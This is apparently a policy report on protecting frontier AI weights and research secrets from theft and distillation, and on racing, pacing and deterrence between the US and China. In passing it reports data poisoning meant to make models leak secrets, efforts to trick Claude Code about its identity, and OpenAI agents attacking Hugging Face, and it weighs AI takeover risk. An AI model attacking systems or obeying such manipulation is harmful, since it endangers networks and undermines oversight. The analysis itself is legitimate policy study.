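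Days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, whose plans come closer to dealing with theft. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that one of its vice chairs, the defence official Emil Michael, will build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems. The task force has also commissioned a report on AI risks, including cybersecurity. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

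A reporting system would help the government connect attacks on different labs and warn labs that spies had not yet reached. But labs can only report break-ins they notice, and the most capable spies are the hardest to detect.

Other parts of the government have dealt with espionage mainly through warnings and prosecutions. In July former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning about China, but it concerned distillation rather than stolen weights (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). Federal prosecutors have accused a former OpenAI employee of hiding a recording device in an executive conference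 room, and Jay Clayton has linked the case to competition in AI (EconoTimes, *Jay Clayton Says AI Amplifies Risks to U.S. Digital Infrastructure*, 2026).

The most relevant proposal in Congress may be the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bipartisan bill from 2025. It would have the NSA write a security playbook for highly sensitive AI systems, covering weaknesses, ways to detect threats, and physical protection. Arnold calls the bill a critical first step but says it would also need the help of the FBI, which is responsible for catching spies on American soil. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for high-security data centres, though for the armed forces and intelligence agencies rather than for the labs.

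None of these measures would give lab employees government clearances, put soldiers around data centres or require the NSA to test the labs' defences. Only a state can do these things, so the labs are still making roughly the kind of private effort that Aschenbrenner's expert expected to fail.

The task force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027. Harris and Harris report an estimate that implies that, if the task force then recommended full government protection, a project starting from scratch would reach SL4 between August 2028 and early 2029 at the earliest. The leading labs have already done some of that work and might get there sooner. But Anthropic thinks its models could do the work of large teams of top researchers as early as the beginning of 2027.

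## How a lead leaks without any weights being stolen

Even if every American lab reached SL5 and no spy copied another model file, Chinese labs could still learn how American researchers train their models, train their own models on American models' answers to customers, hire people who used to work at American labs, and read whatever those labs publish. Chinese models have stayed within 14 months of the best American ones since 2023, and nobody has publicly shown that this required stolen weights.

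### Secrets that fit into a conversation

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tried to do for algorithmic insights what RAND had done for weights in 2024. They consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing, and interviewed eight people at greater length. The experts rated how feasible each attack method was for each of the five grades of attacker, and how well various defences would work. The researchers adjusted their security levels where these ratings showed the attackers to be stronger than the defences. Only one of the 20 was an expert in AI research, so the panel probably knew more about how secrets leak than about which secrets are worth stealing.

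The study lists 44 attack vectors, 38 of them taken from the study of weights. The six new ones are:

- former employees
- elicitation, which means drawing secrets out of someone in an apparently innocent chat
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- reading a screen over somebody's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later passes on secrets

Few of these would help a thief steal a file of more than a terabyte, but any of them could capture a page of notes.

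In the 2024 study, the experts gave an amateur at most a 20 per cent chance of getting closer to the weights by bribing or persuading an insider. They judged it highly feasible for every grade of attacker, including amateurs, to get insights from human sources. The attacker doesn't need to be good with computers. AI researchers like discussing their work, and one at a conference dinner may mention a detail without realising that her company wants it kept secret. Employees who leave a company also remember what they learned there.

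A lab can't monitor every conversation its employees have, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build their defence on compartments, which are groups of people who each know only part of the lab's methods. Dean guesses that 0.5 per cent of the people who know a lab's secrets are passing them to China. If he is right, and 1,000 employees know everything, China almost certainly has a source who knows everything. If the lab instead divides them into 20 compartments of 50, each has a 22 per cent chance of containing a spy, so China would on average learn the secrets of four or five compartments and miss the rest.

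The five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) are meant to stop the same five grades of attacker as the security levels for model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate them with a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data. She needs to know how another team's secret training recipe responds to different kinds of data.

| Level | What happens when Dr Chen asks |
|---|---|
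| ISL1 | She reads the whole recipe in an internal archive that any employee can open |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary |
| ISL3 | A member of the other team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and software logs the transfer and raises an alert |
| ISL4 | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark unique to her, and each team's files have separate encryption keys |
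| ISL5 | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, and staff carry the summary between shielded buildings on a drive |

At ISL5, a hacker who controlled every computer in Dr Chen's building would learn nothing about the recipe beyond the summary. But Dr Chen would wait much longer for an answer, and might never have the conversation that gave her a better idea. The experts agreed that compartments were essential, but disagreed about whether the higher levels were worth the lost productivity. Those from ordinary cybersecurity also doubted the need for the shielded and soundproofed rooms that those from intelligence agencies considered essential.

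Aschenbrenner is fairly hopeful about keeping insights secret. In Situational Awareness, he guesses that only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of a given breakthrough. He points out that an employee of a trading firm such as Jane Street could give away the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation, yet these firms keep their edge. But two months before he published this, Jane Street had sued two former traders, accusing them of taking a valuable strategy to a competitor. Trading firms also mostly have to worry about each other, rather than about a foreign intelligence service.

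### Whether secrets are worth ten times the compute

Aschenbrenner claims that if American labs can protect their algorithmic secrets, the advantage "could easily be worth 10x-100x compute". RAND's figures offer a way to test this. The compute needed for a fixed result has halved about every eight months, so a lab whose methods are *m* months ahead needs less compute than its rival by a factor of:

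2^(*m*/8)

| Lead in methods | Equivalent advantage in compute |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times |
| 27 months | 10 times |
| 53 months | 100 times |

Aschenbrenner assumes nearly the same rate of progress, about a threefold gain a year. He estimates a much larger advantage because he expected American labs to be years ahead. The secrets have to last more than two years to be worth ten times the compute, and nearly four and a half years to be worth a hundred times.

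So far the lead in methods seems to have been much shorter. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also report that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with better methods, the total gain is about 15-fold a year. If Chinese labs had a tenth of the compute and methods ten times worse, they would be behind by a factor of 100, which is about 20 months at that rate. The measured gap is closer to six months. This comparison is rough because labs put different shares of their compute into any one model, but it suggests that Chinese methods, including distillation, are much less than ten times worse.

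Aschenbrenner's better argument doesn't depend on the average rate of progress. He thought labs would soon run out of text to train on, and would then need a new idea to get better models from more compute. A country without that idea would be stuck, however many chips it had. He expected the idea to come from reinforcement learning, synthetic data or something similar.

He was largely right about the idea. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before answering. Several labs followed within months, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, using perhaps a tenth of o1's training compute, though Epoch AI's figure for o1 is a guess. RAND gives reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and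 reverse-engineer.

The 10-to-100-times claim therefore looks too high for the present lead, but it could become more realistic if AI speeds up research. If models tripled the pace at which methods improve, a nine-month lead in methods would be worth ten times the compute. The leader would then lose far more from a leaked insight than it does now.

### The September advisory and the replies to it

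OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking its models into revealing their normally hidden reasoning steps and training R1 on them. On 8 September 2026, the American government made a much broader accusation in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026).

The agencies allege that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models in millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly hid behind resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. According to the agencies, MiniMax also tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product.

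The most important claim by NSA, CISA and FBI is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' AI development rather than a supplement to it. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but these are better evidence of how much the companies wanted the data than of how much it improved their models.

The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models.

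China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan (2026), *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies for it (Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It had made a similar argument in July, when, according to the Georgetown research centre CSET, it flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries (introduction to CSET's translation of the statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*).

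DeepSeek has said that it trained V3 on ordinary web pages and did not intentionally use synthetic data from OpenAI, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. Some of those pages may still have contained ChatGPT's answers.

In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop Kimi K3. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so his team must have set a world record by training a frontier model in 15 days (Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Anthropic had actually launched Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before K3 came out. Five weeks is probably too short to build a model of K3's size from scratch, but it may be long enough to train a nearly finished one on another model's answers.

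### What a rival can learn from a model's answers

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one gives to every possible next token. Customers of American labs normally see only the text, not these probabilities, so a rival has to train its model to imitate the text.

Even so, the student can learn a lot. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, and Epoch AI compares the results. AIME and MATH test mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. The sizes count only the weights a model uses for each token.

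| Model | Size, in billions of weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Small student | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The small student model nearly matches its teacher on MATH but scores almost a third lower on GPQA, which requires more knowledge. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of several for GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more for MATH. It concludes that distillation probably shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several without closing it, but stresses that the evidence is patchy.

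A rival can't get the whole training process through distillation. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the developers adjust the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. The attempts have to come from the model that is learning, and producing them takes most of the compute. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, makes this point in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, and adds that Chinese labs' published work shows they are very good at this kind of training. A researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that also distills other companies' models, agrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that another model's answers mostly provide a starting point and the big gains come from reinforcement learning.

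A model's reasoning steps are more useful to a rival than its final answers because they show how the model reached them. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Chinese researchers have worked on copying this reasoning ability, which is the most expensive to build. Some of their papers are about avoiding detection, and many of those come from people linked to the armed forces or the defence industry. American labs now usually hide the steps, but this doesn't always work. In October the security firm Xint described a flaw at OpenAI that let its researchers move reasoning steps from one model to another (Townsend, 2026, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*).

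### How much of the gap distillation closes

Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese labs. In the campaigns that Anthropic exposed in February, DeepSeek made only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges, which he thinks would have a negligible effect on a new model. Moonshot made 3.4 million and MiniMax more than 13 million. Lambert estimates that these two collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of training. But he warns that adding another model's answers to the training data can unexpectedly make the new model worse, so using them well also takes research.

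Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other experts defended Moonshot after Kratsios's accusation. Some pointed to the lack of public evidence and others to K3's own technical innovations. Epoch AI also credits DeepSeek with original work, including a more efficient method of reinforcement learning called GRPO.

The White House wrote in an April memorandum that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can match it on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had recently stopped being consistently true, and gave the hacking abilities of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as an example. A distilled model can surpass the original if its developers add good training of their own. Lambert notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was once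 better than its larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus into Sonnet so well. But in CAISI's tests in July, GLM 5.1's successor was still far behind Claude Mythos Preview at hacking.

Epoch AI's conclusion can be converted very roughly into months. If distillation cuts the compute a Chinese lab needs by a factor of three to five, and better methods and more compute together bring a 15-fold gain each year, then distillation saves the lab about five to seven months. The estimates from DeepSeek researchers that Parekh repeats imply a similar saving of three to six months.

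If these guesses are about right, stopping distillation could double the American lead. This partly supports the agencies' view that distillation is more than a supplement. But a Chinese lab that only distilled would still have no reinforcement learning, no efficient software for its chips and no way to get ahead, so calling distillation the "critical core" probably goes too far.

### People, papers and independent discovery

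Researchers can legally carry insights from one company to another when they change jobs. Most of the leading American labs are in California, where nearly all agreements not to work for a competitor are unenforceable. A lab can sue someone who takes documents, but it's much harder to stop a former employee from using their knowledge of which experiments failed. That knowledge can save a new employer months of work and a lot of compute.

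Aschenbrenner worries in Situational Awareness that a Chinese lab could offer a researcher at an American lab $100 million. In practice, pay seems to draw researchers toward American labs. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. Strict vetting could push some of them out.

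Papers used to spread insights even faster, because until a few years ago labs published nearly everything, including the transformer. Aschenbrenner points out that the leading American labs have largely stopped publishing, and he expected this to widen the gap between countries. Chinese labs still publish a great deal, so American researchers can read about Chinese advances more easily than Chinese researchers can read about American ones.

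Secrecy also can't stop other people from having the same idea. Often they only need to know that something works. After Roger Bannister ran the first mile in under four minutes in 1954, another runner did it within seven weeks. Epoch AI thinks AI is similar, with one lab's breakthrough persuading the others to work seriously on reproducing it. A small group of academics came close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, using limited public information.

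Epoch AI notes that even if a rival understood a new method on the day of its release, it would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could learn everything from others. A lead of a few months can therefore survive leaks of this kind. But the lead of one to two years that Aschenbrenner wants for safety would require the important ideas to stay secret for much longer than those behind reasoning models or AlphaFold 2 did.

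### Selling access to the model

Labs pay for chips partly by selling access to their models, and any customer could try to distill those models by training another model on their outputs. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distill R1. If a lab's models wrote a trillion tokens a day, they would produce that many in about six minutes. The lab would find it very hard to notice someone collecting those tokens over three months through thousands of accounts.

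At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, Lambert's 150 to 400 billion tokens would also cost only about $2 million to $6 million. The labs that sold them would earn almost nothing compared with their research spending, and would refuse the business if they could tell which customers were responsible.

Labs can make distillation harder while still selling access to their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information about suspected distillers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to a commentary from Fudan University that cites Bloomberg. This should make it harder for a company banned by one lab to move to another. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise labs to subtly alter the answers they give to suspects. But a lab that suspects the wrong customer would then be giving an honest business worse answers without telling it. In her Senate testimony,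 the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) described the general problem as a trade-off between preventing misuse and making products easy to use.

A lab could instead keep its best model for its own staff. Rivals can't distill a model they can't query, and they might not learn that its new abilities were possible. The lab would need fewer copies of the weights in fewer places, and could move chips from serving customers to research. It could still sell weaker models. But its insights would continue to leak through employees, and it would lose income it needs for the next generation of chips.

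A rough calculation shows how much income a lab could afford to lose by keeping its models internal. Suppose that doing so adds three to six months to its lead, as the DeepSeek researchers' estimates for distillation imply, and that, as before, seven times as much compute doubles the pace of research. Over three years, the lab would come out ahead if the lost income reduced its research compute by less than about 22 per cent for a three-month gain, or 40 per cent for a six-month gain. If the lost income halved its research compute, research would slow by about 22 per cent and the lab would lose nearly eight months.

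The loss could easily be that large, because customers have alternatives. Open-weight models are only about four months behind, so a lab that held back each new model for six months might end up charging for something no better than what people could download free. The delay would also leave open-weight developers with less to distill, and they might fall further behind, but this would take time, and the lab would have to cover its expenses in the meantime.

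Lambert suggests as a compromise that labs offer their best models only inside their own products and not let other companies build on them directly. He doesn't expect this soon, calling direct access "a fundamental offering that no leading lab will risk walking back from". Keeping models internal would also defeat the purpose of a lead for people who want AI to spread through the American economy.

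Labs would also have to act together to withhold their newest models. If Anthropic kept its newest model internal while OpenAI and Google sold theirs, American customers would switch to OpenAI and Google, and Chinese developers would distill those companies' models instead.

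## What follows if the weights cannot be secured

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner leaves open whether the United States should press ahead or wait if it were close to superintelligence but years away from adequate security. Pressing ahead would almost certainly give up the American lead, but China would only draw level. Waiting might preserve the lead, but it could also let China move ahead.

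The United States may face this choice soon, because labs could automate much of their research before they reach SL5. The United States could keep racing and rely on its chips, hold back dangerous models until labs can protect them, or let the threat of sabotage restrain everyone. It could also refuse to race, or try to slow down together with its rivals.

### Racing on and relying on chips

Some people would continue the race anyway and rely on America's chips to rebuild its lead after a theft. Rebuilding the lead could take less than a year or much longer. Their best evidence comes from Anthropic's case for export controls and Chhabra's Senate testimony, though neither suggests that a theft would be harmless.

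Aschenbrenner objects that China might build faster. He expected a 100-gigawatt computing cluster to be much easier for China to build than for the United States. Such a cluster would use more than 50 times as much power as OpenAI's chips drew at the end of 2025. Supporters can reply that the cluster would also need chips, and that Huawei produces only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

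His worry about safety is harder to answer, because in the first months after a theft, extra chips would not give the leader time to pause. Anthropic wants to avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck" competition, but a theft at the wrong moment would produce one.

Relying on chips makes more sense if the competition lasts a long time. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions whether a short window will decide it, noting that in January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI smarter than almost all people in 2026 or 2027, while the company's more recent scenarios describe 2028. If no short window is decisive, the leader has time to recover from several thefts but less reason to rush.

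### Holding back training until the labs are secure

A government could forbid labs to train a dangerous model until they can protect it. Labs would need approval before training starts, because a thief can copy the weights during the training run.

A lab might first tell a regulator how much compute it planned to use and what smaller models trained in the same way could do. The regulator would use this to estimate the new model's abilities and decide what security level the lab needed. It would then send skilled attackers to test whether the lab had reached that level. Because estimates of a new model's abilities are often wrong, the lab would also test the model at fixed points during training and stop if it was more capable than expected. Anthropic's policy contained a voluntary version of this rule until February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to pause.

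A broader movement to slow down began in July, when more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* answered with four rules that Washington could impose without waiting for China:

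- Stop improving frontier models for a while, for instance by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers.
- Require companies to spend perhaps 70 per cent of their compute on outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research that they publish.
- Allow only models that finished training at least nine months ago to do AI research.
- Set a maximum level of risk, which outside assessors with access to the companies would measure.

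The group worries mainly that humans could lose control of AI. As an example, it supposes that developing AI at full speed would carry a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that a good version of the fourth rule could reduce this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead. It also thinks slowing down would help against theft, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to steal and distill. If the United States slowed model development while improving security as fast as possible, it might even have a larger lead by the time AI became superhuman.

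One objection to an American slowdown is that China would not wait. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped, because much of its progress comes from American models and methods. These figures imply that, on its own, China would progress at about half the American pace. If China got too close, the United States could speed up again.

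An invented example shows how going slower could produce a larger lead. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and China moves at half the full American pace. American labs need 18 months at full speed to build a superhuman model, but 24 months to secure their weights. Until the weights are secure, Chinese spies can copy the newest American model at any time. The table shows who is ahead when the first superhuman model arrives, and by how many months of American progress at full speed.

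| American pace until the labs are secure | If nobody steals a model | If spies steal models |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | US ahead by 15 months, in month 18 | Level, in month 18 |
| Half speed | US ahead by 9 months, in month 30 | US ahead by 3 months, in month 30 |
| Complete stop | US ahead by 3 months, in month 42 | China ahead by 6 months, in month 36 |

After a theft, half speed leaves the United States with a larger lead than full speed, because the labs finish their defences six months before the superhuman model arrives and the country can use that time to pull ahead. On average, half speed gives the larger lead if the chance of theft is above two-thirds. Someone who only wants enough of a lead for a six-month safety pause has even more reason to prefer half speed. Either speed leaves enough time for the pause if there is no theft, but only half speed does after one, because China,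 at half the American pace, would need six months to close the three-month gap.

A complete stop would be a bad choice, because spies could still steal the lab's existing models from its servers while China kept working. The example also slightly overstates the case for half speed, because American labs would still release models that Chinese companies could distill.

Weak security would undermine some of the rules. If American labs could use only models at least nine months old for AI research, a thief who stole the newest model could use it for research immediately, while the labs had to wait. Requiring labs to spend most of their compute on customers would make the weights easier to steal, because it would put more copies in more data centres. If the labs had stopped improving their models, though, those copies would be of older and less dangerous ones.

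### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals could restrain a country's sprint to advanced AI by threatening to sabotage it, and that such threats could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published. They reason that a country that sprints will endanger everyone if it loses control of its AI and have everyone else at its mercy if it keeps control, so other countries have a reason to stop it in either case.

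Rival powers could begin with covert operations that spoil training runs, and go as far as physical attacks on data centres. If every major power knows that its rivals can do this, none should dare to bid for sole control of superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each could retaliate. They believe MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because sabotaging a project is relatively easy.

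Deterrence by threat of sabotage depends on weak security. A rival has to know how close a project is to success and be able to damage it. Progress is hard to judge from outside, because a data centre looks much the same whether its chips are training a superintelligence or answering customers' queries. A lab at SL5 would block most covert ways of monitoring or damaging the project. China could still bomb the building, but a threat to bomb a nuclear-armed country is less credible than a threat to corrupt its files, and much more dangerous to carry out.

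The security weaknesses that would ruin a national race to advanced AI also make covert sabotage a credible threat, so a government can't rely on both secret weights and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

Hendrycks and colleagues want labs to keep weights away from terrorists and small pariah states. Their plan seems to need something like RAND's SL4, which would stop most attackers but let some top-priority Chinese operations through. To hit this narrow target, labs would have to improve their security a great deal and then stop improving it, just as their models became more valuable.

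A country that can get into a lab might also prefer to copy the model rather than destroy it. It would then have the same model as its rival, and a quiet theft is less likely than sabotage to start a war. Supporters of MAIM can reply that a thief with few chips would soon fall behind again, so it would still have a reason to sabotage the leader's next model. This is plausible, but theft would probably be common under MAIM.

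It is also unclear when a country would strike. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964. If the United States held back when it was far stronger than China, a threat against an equal may not be convincing. Hendrycks and colleagues treat preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a well-defined technical problem, but watching rival projects and deciding what would justify an attack as open-ended problems. They suggest that countries spell out how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let others see some of what happens inside. A country trying to sprint in secret would be reluctant to let others see inside its data centres.

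### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the same fears are a reason not to race at all. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give whoever got it first a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. They argue that if those assumptions hold, a race would be too dangerous.

Better security for the American project would replace some of the risk of theft with a risk of war. If China can spy on the project, it can keep up by stealing the results. If it can't, it can expect to be at America's mercy once the project succeeds, and it may attack before then. Strict security might also make an attack easier, since it would tend to concentrate the project in fewer places.

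Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might hold back. The first is that China might not realise what superintelligence could do, in which case the United States has no need to race. The second is that the United States might hide its progress, but electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would reveal a project of this size. The third is that China might think it could still win, which would require a race so close that neither side had time for safety.

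*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Aschenbrenner, who seemed to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war. Supporters of a sprint can answer that attacking a nuclear power would be extremely risky. Katzke and Futerman reply that a government might expect a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike not to escalate. They cite a war game about an AI race in which countries that were behind regularly went to war, though the players did not face the consequences of a real war.

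Critics of a national race also doubt that anyone could gain a decisive advantage safely. If AI improves gradually, rivals have time to keep up or interfere. A country could get far enough ahead only if its AI improved extremely fast, which would leave its researchers the least time to learn how to control it. Even a controlled superintelligence would give enormous power to the few people in charge of it, which might end the democracy that the project was supposed to defend.

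For these reasons, Katzke and Futerman think the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing no matter what the other did. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with made-up payoffs. Both countries get 10 if both hold back, and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same.

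The most important number is the payoff for racing alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, a country would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would not race before choosing not to race itself. Above 10, racing would always be the better choice. Aschenbrenner would presumably put this payoff very high, because he trusts the United States to use superintelligence well. A political leader might also value sole control more than the country's citizens would.

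Theft makes racing alone less valuable, because the winner soon has to share its prize. In another example from the paper, the United States gives itself a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence, and sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If losing control and losing to China are equally bad, racing carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster and waiting a 20 per cent risk, so a government concerned only with its own survival would race. But if China might steal the model, and the close race that followed would be half as bad as losing, racing becomes the worse choice once the chance of theft passes about 22 per cent.

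The 20 per cent figure matters just as much, because if inspections could bring the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent, the United States would do better to wait even if its own weights were perfectly secure. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

### Slowing down without giving up the lead

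Amodei signed the July statement, and in September he published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had been drastically speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

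Amodei wants AI companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. His plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and governments would help where competition law stood in the way. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

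Amodei still wants the United States to stay ahead. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. If they slow down more, he fears that China would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Most published estimates of the lead are well under a year, so the lead alone can't provide the extra year or two he wants. Most of that time would have to come from China slowing down too, or from tighter controls on chips.

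In November he extended the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. None specifically addresses theft, though a risk assessment could cover it. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and would keep export controls while seeking an understanding with China.

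Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects that the plan would damage both of America's ways to win, which are publishing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on and reaching superintelligence first. China already leads in open models, and Leavy reports that Alibaba's Qwen was downloaded three billion times in six months. He thinks rules requiring owners to be able to withdraw a model would prevent American companies from competing, since nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are public.

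Leavy's point about open models is strong for anyone who wants American AI to spread. The argument about reaching superintelligence first depends on keeping the model secret. If Chinese spies can copy it, American labs also help China by finishing first, and they help it more the faster they go. Leavy's objection is therefore strongest against a slowdown by labs that are already secure.

According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees, and supports three bills on chips and chipmaking that Amodei wants Congress to pass. But he thinks Anthropic's attempt to lead the field also encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence.

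Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but warns that an overwhelming American lead could convince China's leaders that they were running out of time to act. China might then move against Taiwan or disrupt American labs. In that case, Amodei's chip controls would make the situation more dangerous the more they succeeded.

### How China answered

China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The Global Times, a state newspaper, quoted Chinese researchers who saw a contradiction in the essay. Xiang Ligang, who writes about the telecoms industry, said that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's cooperation, yet openly wants to widen the American lead and cut China off from chips,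 computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. The headline of an English version of the report, People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), accuses Amodei of a commercial motive.

Some Chinese researchers distrust American labs. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, who writes software for DeepSeek's chips. Liu expects AI to match him at his speciality within a year, but keeps working because he thinks other companies would build it anyway. He believes everyone should have cheap and open access to the best AI, and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced models.

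Xiang has identified a real difficulty. In Katzke and Futerman's example, China holds back because it gains as much as the United States when both hold back. Amodei's plan offers China a safer world in which it remains permanently second, which is worth less to Beijing. China might still accept if it feared losing control of AI, or if it thought it would lose a race. The two governments have at least begun to talk. Amodei's November essay welcomes steps by the White House towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

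IFP also recommends that the United States pursue both aims, extending its lead while using its AI talks with China to draw up guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them.

### Why an agreement needs secure weights

An agreement could limit who trains powerful models, who runs them, or both. Theft would weaken a limit on running them the most. Inspectors can look for a data centre that uses a gigawatt of electricity, but running one copy of a model takes only a handful of chips. If a spy agency copied a restricted model and ran it in a basement, inspectors would probably never find it. If the copy then reached states that had not signed the agreement, the signatories could not recall it.

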